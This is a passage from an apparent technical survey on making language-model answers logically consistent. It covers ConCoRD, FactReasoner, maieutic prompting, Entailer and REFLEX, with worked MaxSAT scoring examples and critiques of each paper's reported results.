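Weighted MaxSAT returns one set of answers and hides how close the runner-up was. The last proposal in *Certified Coherent Reasoning* is to repair the probabilities instead. The program looks for the probability distribution that gives no weight to impossible combinations and is otherwise as close as possible to the model's own. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence,

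KL(*q*, *p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*) ÷ *p*(*x*)),

where *p* is the model's distribution, *q* is the repaired one and *x* runs over the combinations of truth values. The solution is simple. We delete the impossible combinations and scale up the rest until they add up to 1.

If we treat the whale model's six confidences as independent probabilities, only 6.5% of the total probability falls on the 13 combinations that the rules allow. Scaling these up to total 100% gives the following probabilities.

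| Statement | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| mammal | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| fish | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| gills | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| lungs | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| animal | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| breathes air | 0.40 | 0.97 |

The repair leaves an 8% chance that the whale is neither a mammal nor a fish, which the single lowest-penalty answer set would not have shown. *Breathes air* rises from 0.40 to 0.97 because the model's confidence in *mammal* and *lungs* now supports it.

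Projecting onto the nearest coherent set has a precedent in *Iterated Belief Revision Under Resource Constraints* (2018), which does something similar with an agent's observations, using Hamming distance instead of probabilities. Projection does not make the results trustworthy. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) applies this kind of repair to systems built from several language models and warns that the repaired probabilities may be confidently wrong where the components disagree most. It recommends reporting the size of the correction together with a separate test of whether the probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true.

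## Constraints estimated by an inference model: ConCoRD

*BeliefBank* needed 2,612 hand-checked rules to cover 85 animals and plants. Its data contain 601 properties, such as being a dog or having a tail. These form 180,300 pairs, far too many to check practically by hand. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues replaced the hand-checked rules with a second model in a system called ConCoRD ("Consistency Correction through Relation Detection"). ConCoRD passes pairs of answers to an inference model, which is trained to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it, and uses these classifications as constraints.

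### From questions to constraints

ConCoRD works in five steps:

1. The base model, whose answers the system will repair, gives one or more candidate answers to each question, each with a probability.
2. A small converter model turns each question and candidate into a statement. "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "Tbilisi" become "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia".
3. The inference model compares the statements two at a time and returns the likeliest relation for each pair, with a confidence. If each of two statements entails the other, ConCoRD treats them as equivalent.
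4. ConCoRD discards every relation whose confidence is below a threshold, λ (lambda).
5. RC2, a weighted MaxSAT solver, looks for the choice of answers that best fits both the base model's probabilities and the remaining relations.

For a yes/no question, the base model gives a single answer, which the solver can keep or reverse.

The researchers trained only the converter and used the base model and the inference model without further training. About 6,000 of the converter's 67,000 training examples came from *BeliefBank*. These examples made up half of the facts that ConCoRD was later tested on, and they included the correct answers. This probably made little difference to the results, because the converter only had to rephrase them.

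### The score

ConCoRD scores a choice of answers by multiplying factors. Each chosen answer with probability *p* contributes its odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Each relation with confidence *q* contributes 1 if the choice respects it and 1 − *q* if the choice breaks it. When a question has several candidate answers, a hard constraint requires that exactly one be chosen.

The value 1 − *q* comes from treating *q* as the probability that the relation is real. If it is real, the combination that breaks it is impossible, and if the inference model detected it by mistake, it rules nothing out. The combination therefore keeps a share 1 − *q* of the weight it would otherwise have. This reasoning assumes that the inference model's confidences are accurate and its errors independent.

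Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which suits a MaxSAT solver:

score = Σ β·ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) − Σ (1 − β)·ln(1 ÷ (1 − *q*))

The first sum runs over the chosen answers and the second over the broken relations. The parameter β (beta) sets the balance between the two models, from 0, where only the relations count, to 1, where only the base model counts. *BeliefBank* used raw confidences as penalties, whereas ConCoRD uses log odds.

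### Two capitals

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a base model whose most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. Suppose its probabilities for Afghanistan are 0.55 for Tbilisi and 0.45 for Kabul, and for Georgia 0.80 for Tbilisi and 0.20 for another city. Suppose also that the inference model predicts with a confidence of 0.9 that the two statements about Tbilisi contradict each other, and that β is 0.5.

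| Afghanistan | Georgia | From the answers | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | +0.79 | 1.15 | −0.36 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | +0.59 | 0 | **+0.59** |
| Tbilisi | another city | −0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |
| Kabul | another city | −0.79 | 0 | −0.79 |

The solver changes the first answer to Kabul and keeps the second. It would do the same for any β below about 0.85. Above that, the penalty is too small to outweigh the base model's slight preference for Tbilisi.

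The repair succeeds because the wrong answer had the lower confidence. If we swapped the two sets of probabilities, the solver would change the correct answer instead. Logic alone does not forbid one city from being the capital of two countries, so the inference model's verdicts have to depend on knowledge about the world as well as logic.

### Choosing β and λ

The researchers tuned β and λ on labelled questions, with a program that tried 100 to 300 combinations for each base model. The last column below gives the highest base-model confidence at which one contradiction with *q* = 0.9 would still overturn an answer. Macaw, shown in two sizes, is the model from *BeliefBank*. LXMERT and ViLT answer questions about pictures.

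| Base model | β | λ | Highest confidence overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-large | 0.753 | 0.855 | 0.68 |
| Macaw-3B | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.64 |
| ViLT | 0.395 | 0.772 | 0.85 |
| LXMERT | 0.208 | 0.805 | 0.99 |

The same contradiction can therefore overturn a nearly certain answer from LXMERT but only a low-confidence answer from Macaw. β needs more careful tuning than λ because, in a test with ViLT, almost every λ worked well with some β, but some values of β did not work well with any λ.

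ConCoRD thus uses labelled questions instead of labelled rules, and sometimes many of them. It used 1,072 labelled statements for *BeliefBank*, but 123,746 labelled questions for the task about pictures, about 18 times as many as in the test.

### The entailment correction

Suppose the base model accepts that a sparrow is a bird, and the inference model links this statement to ten consequences, of which the base model wrongly rejects two. Keeping "a sparrow is a bird" breaks two relations, whereas rejecting it breaks none, because an entailment always holds when its condition is false. The relations to the eight accepted consequences hold either way, so they give no reason to keep the statement, and the two errors may be enough to overturn a correct answer.

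Mitchell and colleagues therefore tried a different factor for entailments that rewards cases where the condition and consequence are both true. The printed formula doesn't match this description.

| Condition | Consequence | Factor as printed | Probably intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 |
| true | false | √(1 − *q*) | 1 − *q* |
| false | true | √(1 − *q*) | √(1 − *q*) |
| false | false | 1 − *q* | √(1 − *q*) |

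As printed, the lowest factor goes to the case where the condition and consequence are both false, even though that case satisfies the entailment. The case that violates the entailment gets a higher factor. The printed case is most likely a misprint for "condition true, consequence false", and the last column uses this reading.

In the probable version, *L* is the full penalty ln(1 ÷ (1 − *q*)), and we assume that all ten relations have the same confidence. Keeping "a sparrow is a bird" incurs a penalty of 2*L*, one *L* for each rejected consequence. Rejecting it incurs *L*/2 for every relation, or 5*L*. The total penalty from the relations is now lower for keeping a condition than for rejecting it whenever the base model accepts more than half of its consequences.

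The drawback is that every accepted consequence becomes evidence for the condition. For example, accepting "A rat has a tail" would slightly support any statement that entails it. The backward rules in *BeliefBank* had the same weakness.

The correction raised F1 for Macaw-3B from 0.886 to 0.931. It added between 0.5 and 1.3 points in four other combinations of base model and inference model, and lowered ViLT's accuracy from 0.810 to 0.804 in the sixth. The paper's main text says that the correction "consistently improves" performance, which is not true of the ViLT result.

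### Results

The researchers tested ConCoRD on three tasks. The first was answering *BeliefBank*'s yes/no questions. The second was answering groups of related questions about a picture from ConVQA, with the solver choosing between the two most likely answers to each question. The third was answering real search queries from Natural Questions, using three sizes of Google's T5 model.

| Task and base model | Measure | Raw | ConCoRD | Best possible choice |
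|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeliefBank*, Macaw-large | F1 | 0.831 | 0.914 | – |
| *BeliefBank*, Macaw-3B | F1 | 0.855 | 0.931 | – |
| ConVQA, LXMERT | accuracy | 0.656 | 0.706 | 0.824 |
| ConVQA, ViLT | accuracy | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.882 |
| Natural Questions, T5-small | F1 | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.281 |
| Natural Questions, T5-large | F1 | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.393 |
| Natural Questions, T5-3B | F1 | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.423 |

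The last column shows what a perfect chooser would score with the same candidates. ConCoRD achieved between 18% and 30% of the possible gain. The share of ConVQA groups with every answer correct rose from 36.0% to 40.9% for LXMERT and from 48.9% to 54.8% for ViLT.

On Natural Questions, ConCoRD compared four candidate answers with a sentence from a document known to contain the answer, and treated that sentence as certainly true. For example, the base model named Canberra as Australia's first capital, but the solver chose Melbourne after the system added a sentence saying that Melbourne was the initial capital. The test did not compare the model's answers with each other, so the small gains reflect the use of new information rather than consistency.

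About seven in ten of ConCoRD's changes were improvements on every task.

| Task and base model | Changes for the better | Changes for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| *BeliefBank*, Macaw-3B | 723 | 277 |
| ConVQA, LXMERT | 576 | 238 |
| Natural Questions, T5-3B | 168 | 69 |

Some failures on ConVQA were unrelated to logic. In one, neither candidate answer was correct. In another, the converter garbled the statement, so the inference model found no useful relation. In a third, the answer "sky" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "in sky". But one failure was the familiar kind, in which a confident wrong answer made the solver change a correct one.

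To see which relations mattered, the researchers removed either the entailments or the contradictions and tuned β and λ again.

| Base model | Both kinds | Only contradictions | Only entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-large | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.827 |
| Macaw-3B | 0.931 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| LXMERT | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.700 |
| ViLT | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.800 |

On Natural Questions, the choice of constraints made almost no difference. On *BeliefBank*, the smaller Macaw benefited mostly from contradictions and the larger one mostly from entailments, and the paper does not explain why. With entailments alone, Macaw-large, the smaller model, scored 0.827, slightly below its raw score of 0.831. A β close to 1 would have left its answers unchanged, so the settings tuned on seven animals and plants did not suit the other 85.

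### Why estimated relations beat hand-made rules

When *BeliefBank*'s own rules replaced the estimated relations, F1 reached only 0.862 for Macaw-large and 0.905 for Macaw-3B. This is surprising because most of the correct labels came from those hand-made rules, which should have given them an advantage. For Macaw-3B, the estimated relations even produced more consistent answers (0.947 versus 0.936), although consistency was measured with the hand-made rules.

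Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than strictly following a fixed list. The list's limited coverage is probably part of the reason. They count 4,060 rules in the data, which link at most 2.3% of the possible pairs of properties. An inference model can assess any pair, including absurd ones that no one would think to write a rule for. For example, Macaw once answered that a poodle is a bathroom, and detecting the contradiction with "a poodle is a dog" would help to remove that answer.

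The inference model may also have contributed factual knowledge of its own. A rule in *BeliefBank* applies in the same way to every animal, but the inference model's input contains the animal's name, so anything the model learned about poodles in training can affect its verdicts on sentences about them. If so, part of the gain came from combining two models' knowledge rather than from logic. Replacing the names with invented words in the inference model's input would separate the two effects, but the researchers did not try this.

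Another possible explanation is the value of β. The researchers report retuning β for each kind of relation, but they don't say whether they did so for the hand-made rules. If they didn't, a β suited to the estimated relations may have given those rules too much or too little weight.

### When the inference model is wrong

The solver does not check the relations that the inference model predicts, so a false positive becomes a constraint like any other. Macaw-3B's F1 ranged from 0.892 to 0.931 depending only on the choice of inference model. The inference model that did best on *BeliefBank* did worst of the three on Natural Questions.

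Some errors can be detected without labels because the verdicts break the rules of logic. Contradiction is symmetric, but when *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) had language models judge pairs of mathematical sentences in both orders, 49 of 495 contradictions were found in only one order. Entailment should also be transitive, and *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) checks this on triples of sampled answers to test whether an inference model is good enough for building a graph. ConCoRD did no such checks. When it found the same constraint more than once, it kept the version with the highest confidence. This prevents the double counting that affected *BeliefBank*, but a false contradiction in one order could be enough to impose a constraint.

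Other errors come from reducing a relation to a single label. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on filling in the unstated steps of arguments, gives an example about a woman called Maya. An inference model's verdicts produce these two clauses, among others:

| Clause | Penalty |
|---|---|
| If Maya enters the office, she is present at the office | 98 |
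| If Maya leaves the office, she is not present at the office | 66 |

If Maya enters and then leaves, one clause must be broken. The first has the higher penalty even though it ignores time, so a solver using only these clauses would break the second and conclude that she is still there. The paper also repeats the calculation for the other labels each link might have, not just the most likely one, and combines the results.

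### Conflicts among three statements

ConCoRD compares statements two at a time, so it cannot represent a conflict that exists only among three or more. The paper's opening example appears to be such a conflict. Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird, that a bird has feet, and that a sparrow does not have feet. Any two of these answers can be true together.

The system can still catch this conflict if the inference model has learned from its own training that birds have feet. It can then predict that "a sparrow is a bird" entails "a sparrow has feet" without using Macaw's second answer, so the constraint would be the same if Macaw had denied that birds have feet. This works for common knowledge, but not for facts particular to a case. For example, an inference model can't work out from general knowledge that a certain train arrives at either 8 or 9, so it has no basis for finding a conflict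 when a language model denies both times in separate answers.

The number of comparisons is a practical limit. *BeliefBank* has about 149 statements for each animal or plant, which make about 11,000 pairs. The solver needed less than 4 milliseconds per question, so the comparisons take most of the computing time. Pairwise comparison also misses conflicts that appear only among three or more statements, and both are reasons why He and colleagues avoided it in QXR.

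### Language models as the source of relations

The inference models of 2022 were small by later standards, and newer systems often use a general language model instead. The closest successor to ConCoRD is IBM's *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025). It splits a long answer into short claims, retrieves passages to check each one against, and has a relation model label the pairs. Its factors are nearly the same as ConCoRD's, with *q* for a relation that holds and 1 − *q* for one that is broken, but it calculates the probability that each claim is true instead of looking for the single best set.

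In one of their examples, one passage supports a claim with a confidence of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a confidence of 0.9, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. Adding a third passage, which is neutral to the claim but contradicts the second passage, raises that probability to 0.59 because it makes the second passage less likely to be true.

The researchers tested the system on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had labelled each claim as supported or not. The narrow version compared each claim only with the passages retrieved for it, while the broad version compared every claim with every passage. The scores are F1.

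| Relation model | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, a small model of the kind ConCoRD used | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a general language model | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A larger graph helps only if its links are reliable enough. With the small model, more comparisons made the results worse. The average number of claims marked as contradicted rose from 5 to 16 per biography, out of about 31, although people had labelled 20 as supported. With Llama it rose only from 1 to 2, and the extra comparisons found support that the narrow version had missed.

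The broad version also beat three methods that ask a language model directly whether the passages support a claim, the best of which scored 0.73 with Llama. Adding relations between the passages left F1 at 0.83, which Marinescu and colleagues attribute to most passages agreeing with each other. They suspect that false entailments still inflated the number of supported claims on questions without labelled answers.

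The system's main drawback is the number of comparisons it needs. For 31 claims with three passages each, the broad version makes up to 2,883 comparisons, while a direct method needs about 31 prompts. The system also never compares two claims from the same answer, so it measures support from outside sources rather than consistency. *FactCorrector* (2026) builds on the same graph to correct long answers.

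*Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) relies more on comparing statements with each other than ConCoRD does. A language model reads a list of statements and marks each pair as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. A program then divides the statements into an accepted and a rejected group, separating as many inconsistent pairs as it can while keeping consistent ones together. Swapping the two groups gives the same score, so choosing which group to accept as true requires other information. ConCoRD uses the base model's probabilities for this.

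An example in the paper shows that the best division of such a graph can accept a false statement. The statements concern Dutch cities, and every best division accepts that The Hague is the capital, because parliament and the prime minister are there. The capital is Amsterdam, but a division that accepts this was only nearly optimal. Huntsman and Thomas also note that the classical version of their method has no natural way to relate three or more statements, and propose MaxSAT clauses as a remedy.

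More accurate constraints can still leave a solver with little to repair. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), several models labelled how pairs of story events relate in time, such as whether one comes before, contains or overlaps the other. These relations combine according to exact rules, so a program could repair the labels without an inference model. On the pairs that the models had answered, repair changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points, from 0.585 to 0.610 for Qwen. DeepSeek's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, and its labels had almost no contradictions even though 24.7% of them were wrong.

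## Belief graphs that the model writes itself

The rules in *BeliefBank* came from people, and those in ConCoRD came from an inference model. Rules can also come from the language model that gives the answers. For example, an experimenter asks the model why giraffes give live birth, and it answers that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The experimenter then asks whether each reason is true and whether the reasons together imply the conclusion. If the model accepts the inference, it becomes a rule in the belief graph. The reasons become new statements, which the experimenter can ask the model to justify in turn.

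The questions about the reasons are necessary because models often reject what they have written. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, then asked the same models in a separate query whether the result was an example. The paper's incoherence score is 0 if a model's answers never disagree and 1 if they disagree as often as random answers would. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, so the models contradicted themselves in 1% to 32% of cases. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that a yes/no check misses some of this disagreement, and instead correlates a model's log odds of writing an answer with its log odds of accepting it. The correlation was 0.76 for Gemma-2-2B on questions about which category a thing belongs to.

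### Maieutic prompting

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these systems to use a MaxSAT solver. The method is named after Socrates' practice of questioning people until their contradictions came out. The researchers had read 100 explanations by GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Many did not support the answer that followed, and GPT-3 rejected some of them when asked. It also answered "true" to both "one is a number that comes before zero" and "one is a number that comes after zero".

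The method builds a tree of explanations:

1. The model completes both "true, because" and "false, because" for the original statement. For "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", its reason for "false" was that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek.
2. The program asks about each explanation and its negation. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the paper calls the explanation "logically integral", and the branch ends there.
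3. If not, the model writes reasons for and against the explanation. The program goes two levels deep and removes branches that never reach an integral explanation, which leaves at most 18 explanations.
4. A weighted MaxSAT solver chooses the truth values that satisfy the greatest total weight of clauses.

The solver receives a clause for each explanation *E* at the end of a branch, with the weight

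*w* = (*p*(*E*) − *p*(not *E*)) ÷ (*p*(*E*) + *p*(not *E*)),

where *p* is the probability that the model answers "true". Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a weight of 0.5. When the model rejects *E*, the printed formula gives a negative weight, which would push the solver towards accepting *E*, so the program presumably ignores the sign.

Jung and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 on three sets of true/false questions about common sense and facts. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

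| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Majority vote over 20 explanations | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

The second level of the tree was essential. With only one level, accuracy on Com2Sense was 61.3%, about the same as a majority vote. A third level added nothing.

The rules in these results came from a small inference model, much as in ConCoRD. The researchers had first estimated them from GPT-3 by comparing how likely it was to write an explanation after "true" and after "false". With those estimates, accuracy on Com2Sense was 65.6%, so switching to the inference model accounts for almost half of the gain over asking GPT-3 directly.

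Kassner and colleagues object that nobody checked these rules against the model's own answers. Nobody asked GPT-3, for example, whether being a character in Star Trek rules out being part of Star Wars. This matters little if the aim is a correct answer, but it does matter for a consistency score, because a broken rule may show only that two models disagree. They also note that the rules cannot combine premises, as the argument about giraffes requires.

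### A model trained to check its reasons

Kassner and colleagues built their system, REFLEX, on a model that can make both checks. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) describe this model in *Entailer*. It has 11 billion parameters and can write premises for a statement, judge whether a statement is true, and judge whether premises imply a conclusion.

An early version of Entailer could only write premises, and it produced them for false statements as readily as for true ones. For example, it supported the statement that a rabbit has six legs with the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The reasoning step is valid, but the second premise is false. The researchers collected 3,673 arguments for wrong answers and had crowd workers label the premises and the reasoning step separately. Entailer learned its two judging tasks partly from these labels.

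Entailer scores an argument by multiplying together its confidence in each premise and its confidence that the premises imply the conclusion. An argument is most useful when the conclusion is uncertain but the premises are not. For example, Entailer gave an uncertain score to the claim that a suit of armour conducts electricity, but high scores to the premises that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. Choosing the answer with the best argument was about as accurate as asking directly on two sets of multiple-choice questions (75.2% both ways on one set, and 75.4% against 74.1% on the other).

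### How REFLEX builds a graph

Entailer considers each answer option separately and may accept statements that contradict each other. REFLEX puts all the options and their reasons into one graph and looks for conflicts between them.

In Kassner and colleagues' opening example, the question is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. Asked about each animal separately, the model accepts both and is more confident about the spider. REFLEX turns each option into a statement and then works backwards from it:

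1. The model judges the statement and gives a confidence.
2. A small separate model writes the negation, such as "spiders do not give live birth". An either-or rule links the two.
3. The model writes premises that would imply the statement, and judges whether they do. The step becomes a rule.
4. The program repeats all this for the negation and for every premise, up to five levels deep.

For the spider, the model's premises were that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent. Because the program also expands the negation, the graph contains reasons for and against each option. Finally, the program adds the multiple-choice rules: at least one option must be true, and preferably only one.

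The paper reports that its graphs average over 350 nodes and 80 constraints per question, although its appendix gives a figure of about 600 nodes. The solver, RC2, takes less than a millisecond per question. Building the graph takes much longer because each call to the model takes about two seconds.

### The least total cost

Like *BeliefBank*, REFLEX looks for the truth values with the lowest total penalty for reversed answers and broken rules. The paper also gives each assignment of truth values a weight of *e* to the power of minus its penalty, so the assignment with the lowest penalty has the greatest weight. One sentence in the paper has "minimum overall weight" where it should say maximum.

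*BeliefBank* used raw confidences as costs, but REFLEX rescales them. An answer with confidence *c* has a cost of *e*^(9(*c* − 1)), and a step with confidence *c* has a cost of 1.02 × *e*^(36(*c* − 1)).

| Confidence | Cost of reversing an answer | Cost of breaking a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

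A step therefore has almost no influence unless the model's confidence in it is close to 100%. The penalties for breaking an either-or rule (1.1) and for accepting two options (0.98) are the same whatever the model's confidence.

Suppose the model's confidences in the giraffe example are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Accepted statement | Confidence | Cost of reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffes give live birth | 0.65 | 0.04 |
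| Spiders give live birth | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Spiders do not give live birth | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Suppose also that the model is certain that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal, and accepts the step to the giraffe with a confidence of 0.99. Three of the possible repairs are:

| Answers reversed | Cost of reversals | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.10 + 0.98 | 2.08 |
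| "giraffes" and "spiders do not" | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.59 |
| "spiders" | 0.05 | 0 | **0.05** |

Although the model was slightly more confident about the spider than about the giraffe, the solver rejects the spider because of the other statements in the graph.

One setting makes REFLEX worse at finding contradictions. To leave out uncertain cases, the system ignores an either-or rule if the scores of the statement and its negation differ by 0.3 or less. But if a model accepts both "spiders give live birth" and "spiders do not give live birth" with a confidence of 0.95, it clearly contradicts itself, and REFLEX ignores the rule that would catch this. Kassner and colleagues do not say whether ignored rules still count towards the consistency score.

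### Results

REFLEX was tested on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, with 339, 500 and 784 questions. Consistency is again 1 − τ, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy. All scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Consistency, raw | Consistency, repaired | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
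| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

The solver removed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the violations, while the number of correct answers changed by about two on EntailmentBank, five on OBQA and two on QuaRTz. Accuracy rose more on the separate questions used to tune the system's settings, from 78.6% to 81.8%, but this gain did not carry over to the test questions.

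The paper describes the tests as zero-shot, meaning without training on the test datasets. This is not quite true of EntailmentBank, since Entailer was trained on that dataset's training questions.

To see which rules mattered, the researchers hid one kind at a time from the solver and measured consistency on the full graph. They used the tuning questions, where raw consistency was 87.5%.

| Rules available to the solver | Consistency |
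|---|---|
| All | 96.1 |
| All except the multiple-choice rules | 95.8 |
| All except the steps from premises to conclusions | 93.8 |
| All except the either-or rules | 90.4 |

The solver still achieved 6.3 of the 8.6 points of improvement without any of the steps that the model wrote. Most of the gain therefore needed only the statements, their negations and the answer options, so an experimenter could get much of it without asking the model for reasons.

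### Where the reasoning fails

The solver can use the model's reasons to correct a wrong answer. For example, the model denied that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two statements imply the one it denied, so the solver changed the answer to true.

Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 questions from EntailmentBank that REFLEX got wrong.

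| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A missing rule | about 30% | It concluded that people cannot survive the loss of a lung, because no rule said that one lung is enough. |
| A false answer that the solver kept | about 30% | It accepted that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. |
| A false rule | about 10% | Some animals catch prey with trickery and a spider is an animal, so spiders catch prey with trickery. |
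| An ambiguous statement | about 10% | Glaciers could not "always" provide fresh water, because they will not always exist. |
| Several valid answers | about 10% | Both oxygen and water could fill a beach ball. |

The paper says these shares total more than 100% because some questions fit several categories, but the listed figures total 90%.

In the first two categories, the graph can look entirely consistent. The solver can't detect a conflict with a rule that the model never wrote, and the false claims about river deltas support each other.

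### Whether self-written reasons improve accuracy

*BeliefBank*'s solver raised F1 by 16.5 points, whereas REFLEX left accuracy almost unchanged. One reason may be that *BeliefBank*'s rules contained knowledge from people, while REFLEX's rules came from the same model that had made the mistakes. The systems also started with different kinds of errors, so the comparison can't establish whether the source of the rules explains the difference.

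Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, argue that earlier systems relied too heavily on the model's confidences. They measured how often a model gave each level of confidence to statements labelled true and to statements labelled false. The model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 65% of the true statements but also to 32% of the false ones. A confidence that high therefore only about doubles the odds that a statement is true.

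Their system, BTProp, uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that a statement is true, given the model's confidences throughout a tree of related statements. In their example, the model assigns a confidence of only 0.1 to a true statement about the temperature of stars. Suppose the tree adds a consequence of that statement, to which the model assigns 0.95, and a contradictory statement, to which it assigns 0.1. With the measured frequencies and even starting odds, the probability that the original statement is true rises from 0.29 to 0.43. A second such pair would raise it to 0.59.

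BTProp can generate related statements by splitting a statement into parts, writing premises for and against it, or writing corrected versions of it. The researchers tested each method on scientific claims with GPT-3.5 and measured AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a random false statement as more suspect than a random true one.

| Related statements | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (the model's confidence alone) | 75.5 |
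| Parts only | 67.9 |
| Premises only | 70.2 |
| Corrected versions only | 77.4 |
| All three | 79.1 |

Using only premises, the kind of statement REFLEX relies on, gave worse results than using no related statements, though premises may still have helped in combination with the other kinds. On the same claims, maieutic prompting had an F1 of 27.2, compared with 42.1 for the model's confidence alone. But Hou and colleagues chose each method's cut-off to maximise F1, which they couldn't do for maieutic prompting because it returns only "true" or "false". Its accuracy was slightly higher than that of the model's confidence alone.

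Self-written statements can also serve as training data. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. Llama-2-7B wrote statements, then implications and contradictions of each. A program selected the most probable consistent set of truth values, and the researchers trained the model on the result. Its accuracy on CREAK rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step it reached only 77.5%, so resolving the contradictions helped. But training on the original statements alone gave 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than 83.5%.

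They also tried asking the model whether each implication or contradiction held, the kind of check that maieutic prompting lacks. The check removed almost half of the examples, but accuracy barely changed, at 83.7%.

Recent work with newer models often replaces the solver with a formula. *MArgE* (2025) describes argumentative language models, which write a tree of arguments for and against a claim. A formula then combines the strengths of the arguments, and the program accepts the claim if the result is at least 0.5. *MArgE* extends this method to trees written by several models. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) tests a version of the single-model method. The method raised NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.958 to 0.974 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from 0.953 to 0.975 with Qwen3-30B. Scores on the paper's other measure fell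 slightly, and the method required more than four times as much input text.

*Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) tests the narrower skill of finding links between statements that the researchers supply. OpenAI's o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B reconstructed artificial graphs well from a single prompt. This suggests that newer models can judge links reliably, at least in simple artificial cases, but the benchmark does not test which reasons they would write themselves.

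### When the model writes both the answers and the rules

Suppose an experimenter asks the whale model for reasons instead of giving it a list of rules. It might well reply that a whale has gills because it is a fish, that it has lungs because it is a mammal, and that it is an animal for either reason. These reasons match rules 1, 2, 5 and 6 of the original nine, and leave out the fact that a mammal cannot be a fish. The model satisfies all four rules, so its consistency would be 1.00, although the same answers scored 0.44 on the full list.

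Asking about negations makes this much less likely. If the model must also explain why a whale is *not* a fish, it may generate the statements that a whale is a mammal and that no mammal is a fish. It already labels the first statement as true, so the second exposes the conflict with its answer that a whale is a fish. REFLEX prompts the model for such reasons, but the model must still generate the right ones, and missing rules were one of the two most common causes of failure.

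Rules that are easy to satisfy also raise the score. A near-repetition such as "a whale is a mammal because it is a kind of mammal" is almost impossible to break. Adding one for each of the five statements that the whale model accepts would raise its consistency on the nine-rule list from 0.44 to 0.64 (5 of 14 rules broken). Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong by reasoning but right when asked directly, and found that the argument was nearly a tautology in 20% of them. Asking the model whether it accepts the reasoning step does not filter out these arguments, because the step is valid.

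False statements also vary in how hard they are to reject. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". A model that writes absurd alternatives can therefore appear better at checking its own output than a model that writes plausible ones.

Scores from different self-written graphs are therefore not comparable. REFLEX's rise from 87.0% to 96.1% is meaningful because both figures describe answers to the same questions. But if another model scored 92% on its own graph, its answers might be more consistent than Entailer's, or its rules might just be less demanding. The raw scores of 88.2% on OBQA and 85.7% on QuaRTz can't be compared either, although one model produced both.

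Kassner and colleagues argue that such graphs reveal hidden conflicts. ConCoRD compares only the answers it receives, and *BeliefBank* needs a rule somebody has already written. Neither would have queried the model about heating and melting ice to check an answer about a puddle. No practical list of rules would include "if a spider is a rodent and rodents give live birth, spiders give live birth", but a model that accepts both premises and the inference is committed to the conclusion. A graph that the model writes can also cover any question the model can discuss, without new annotation.

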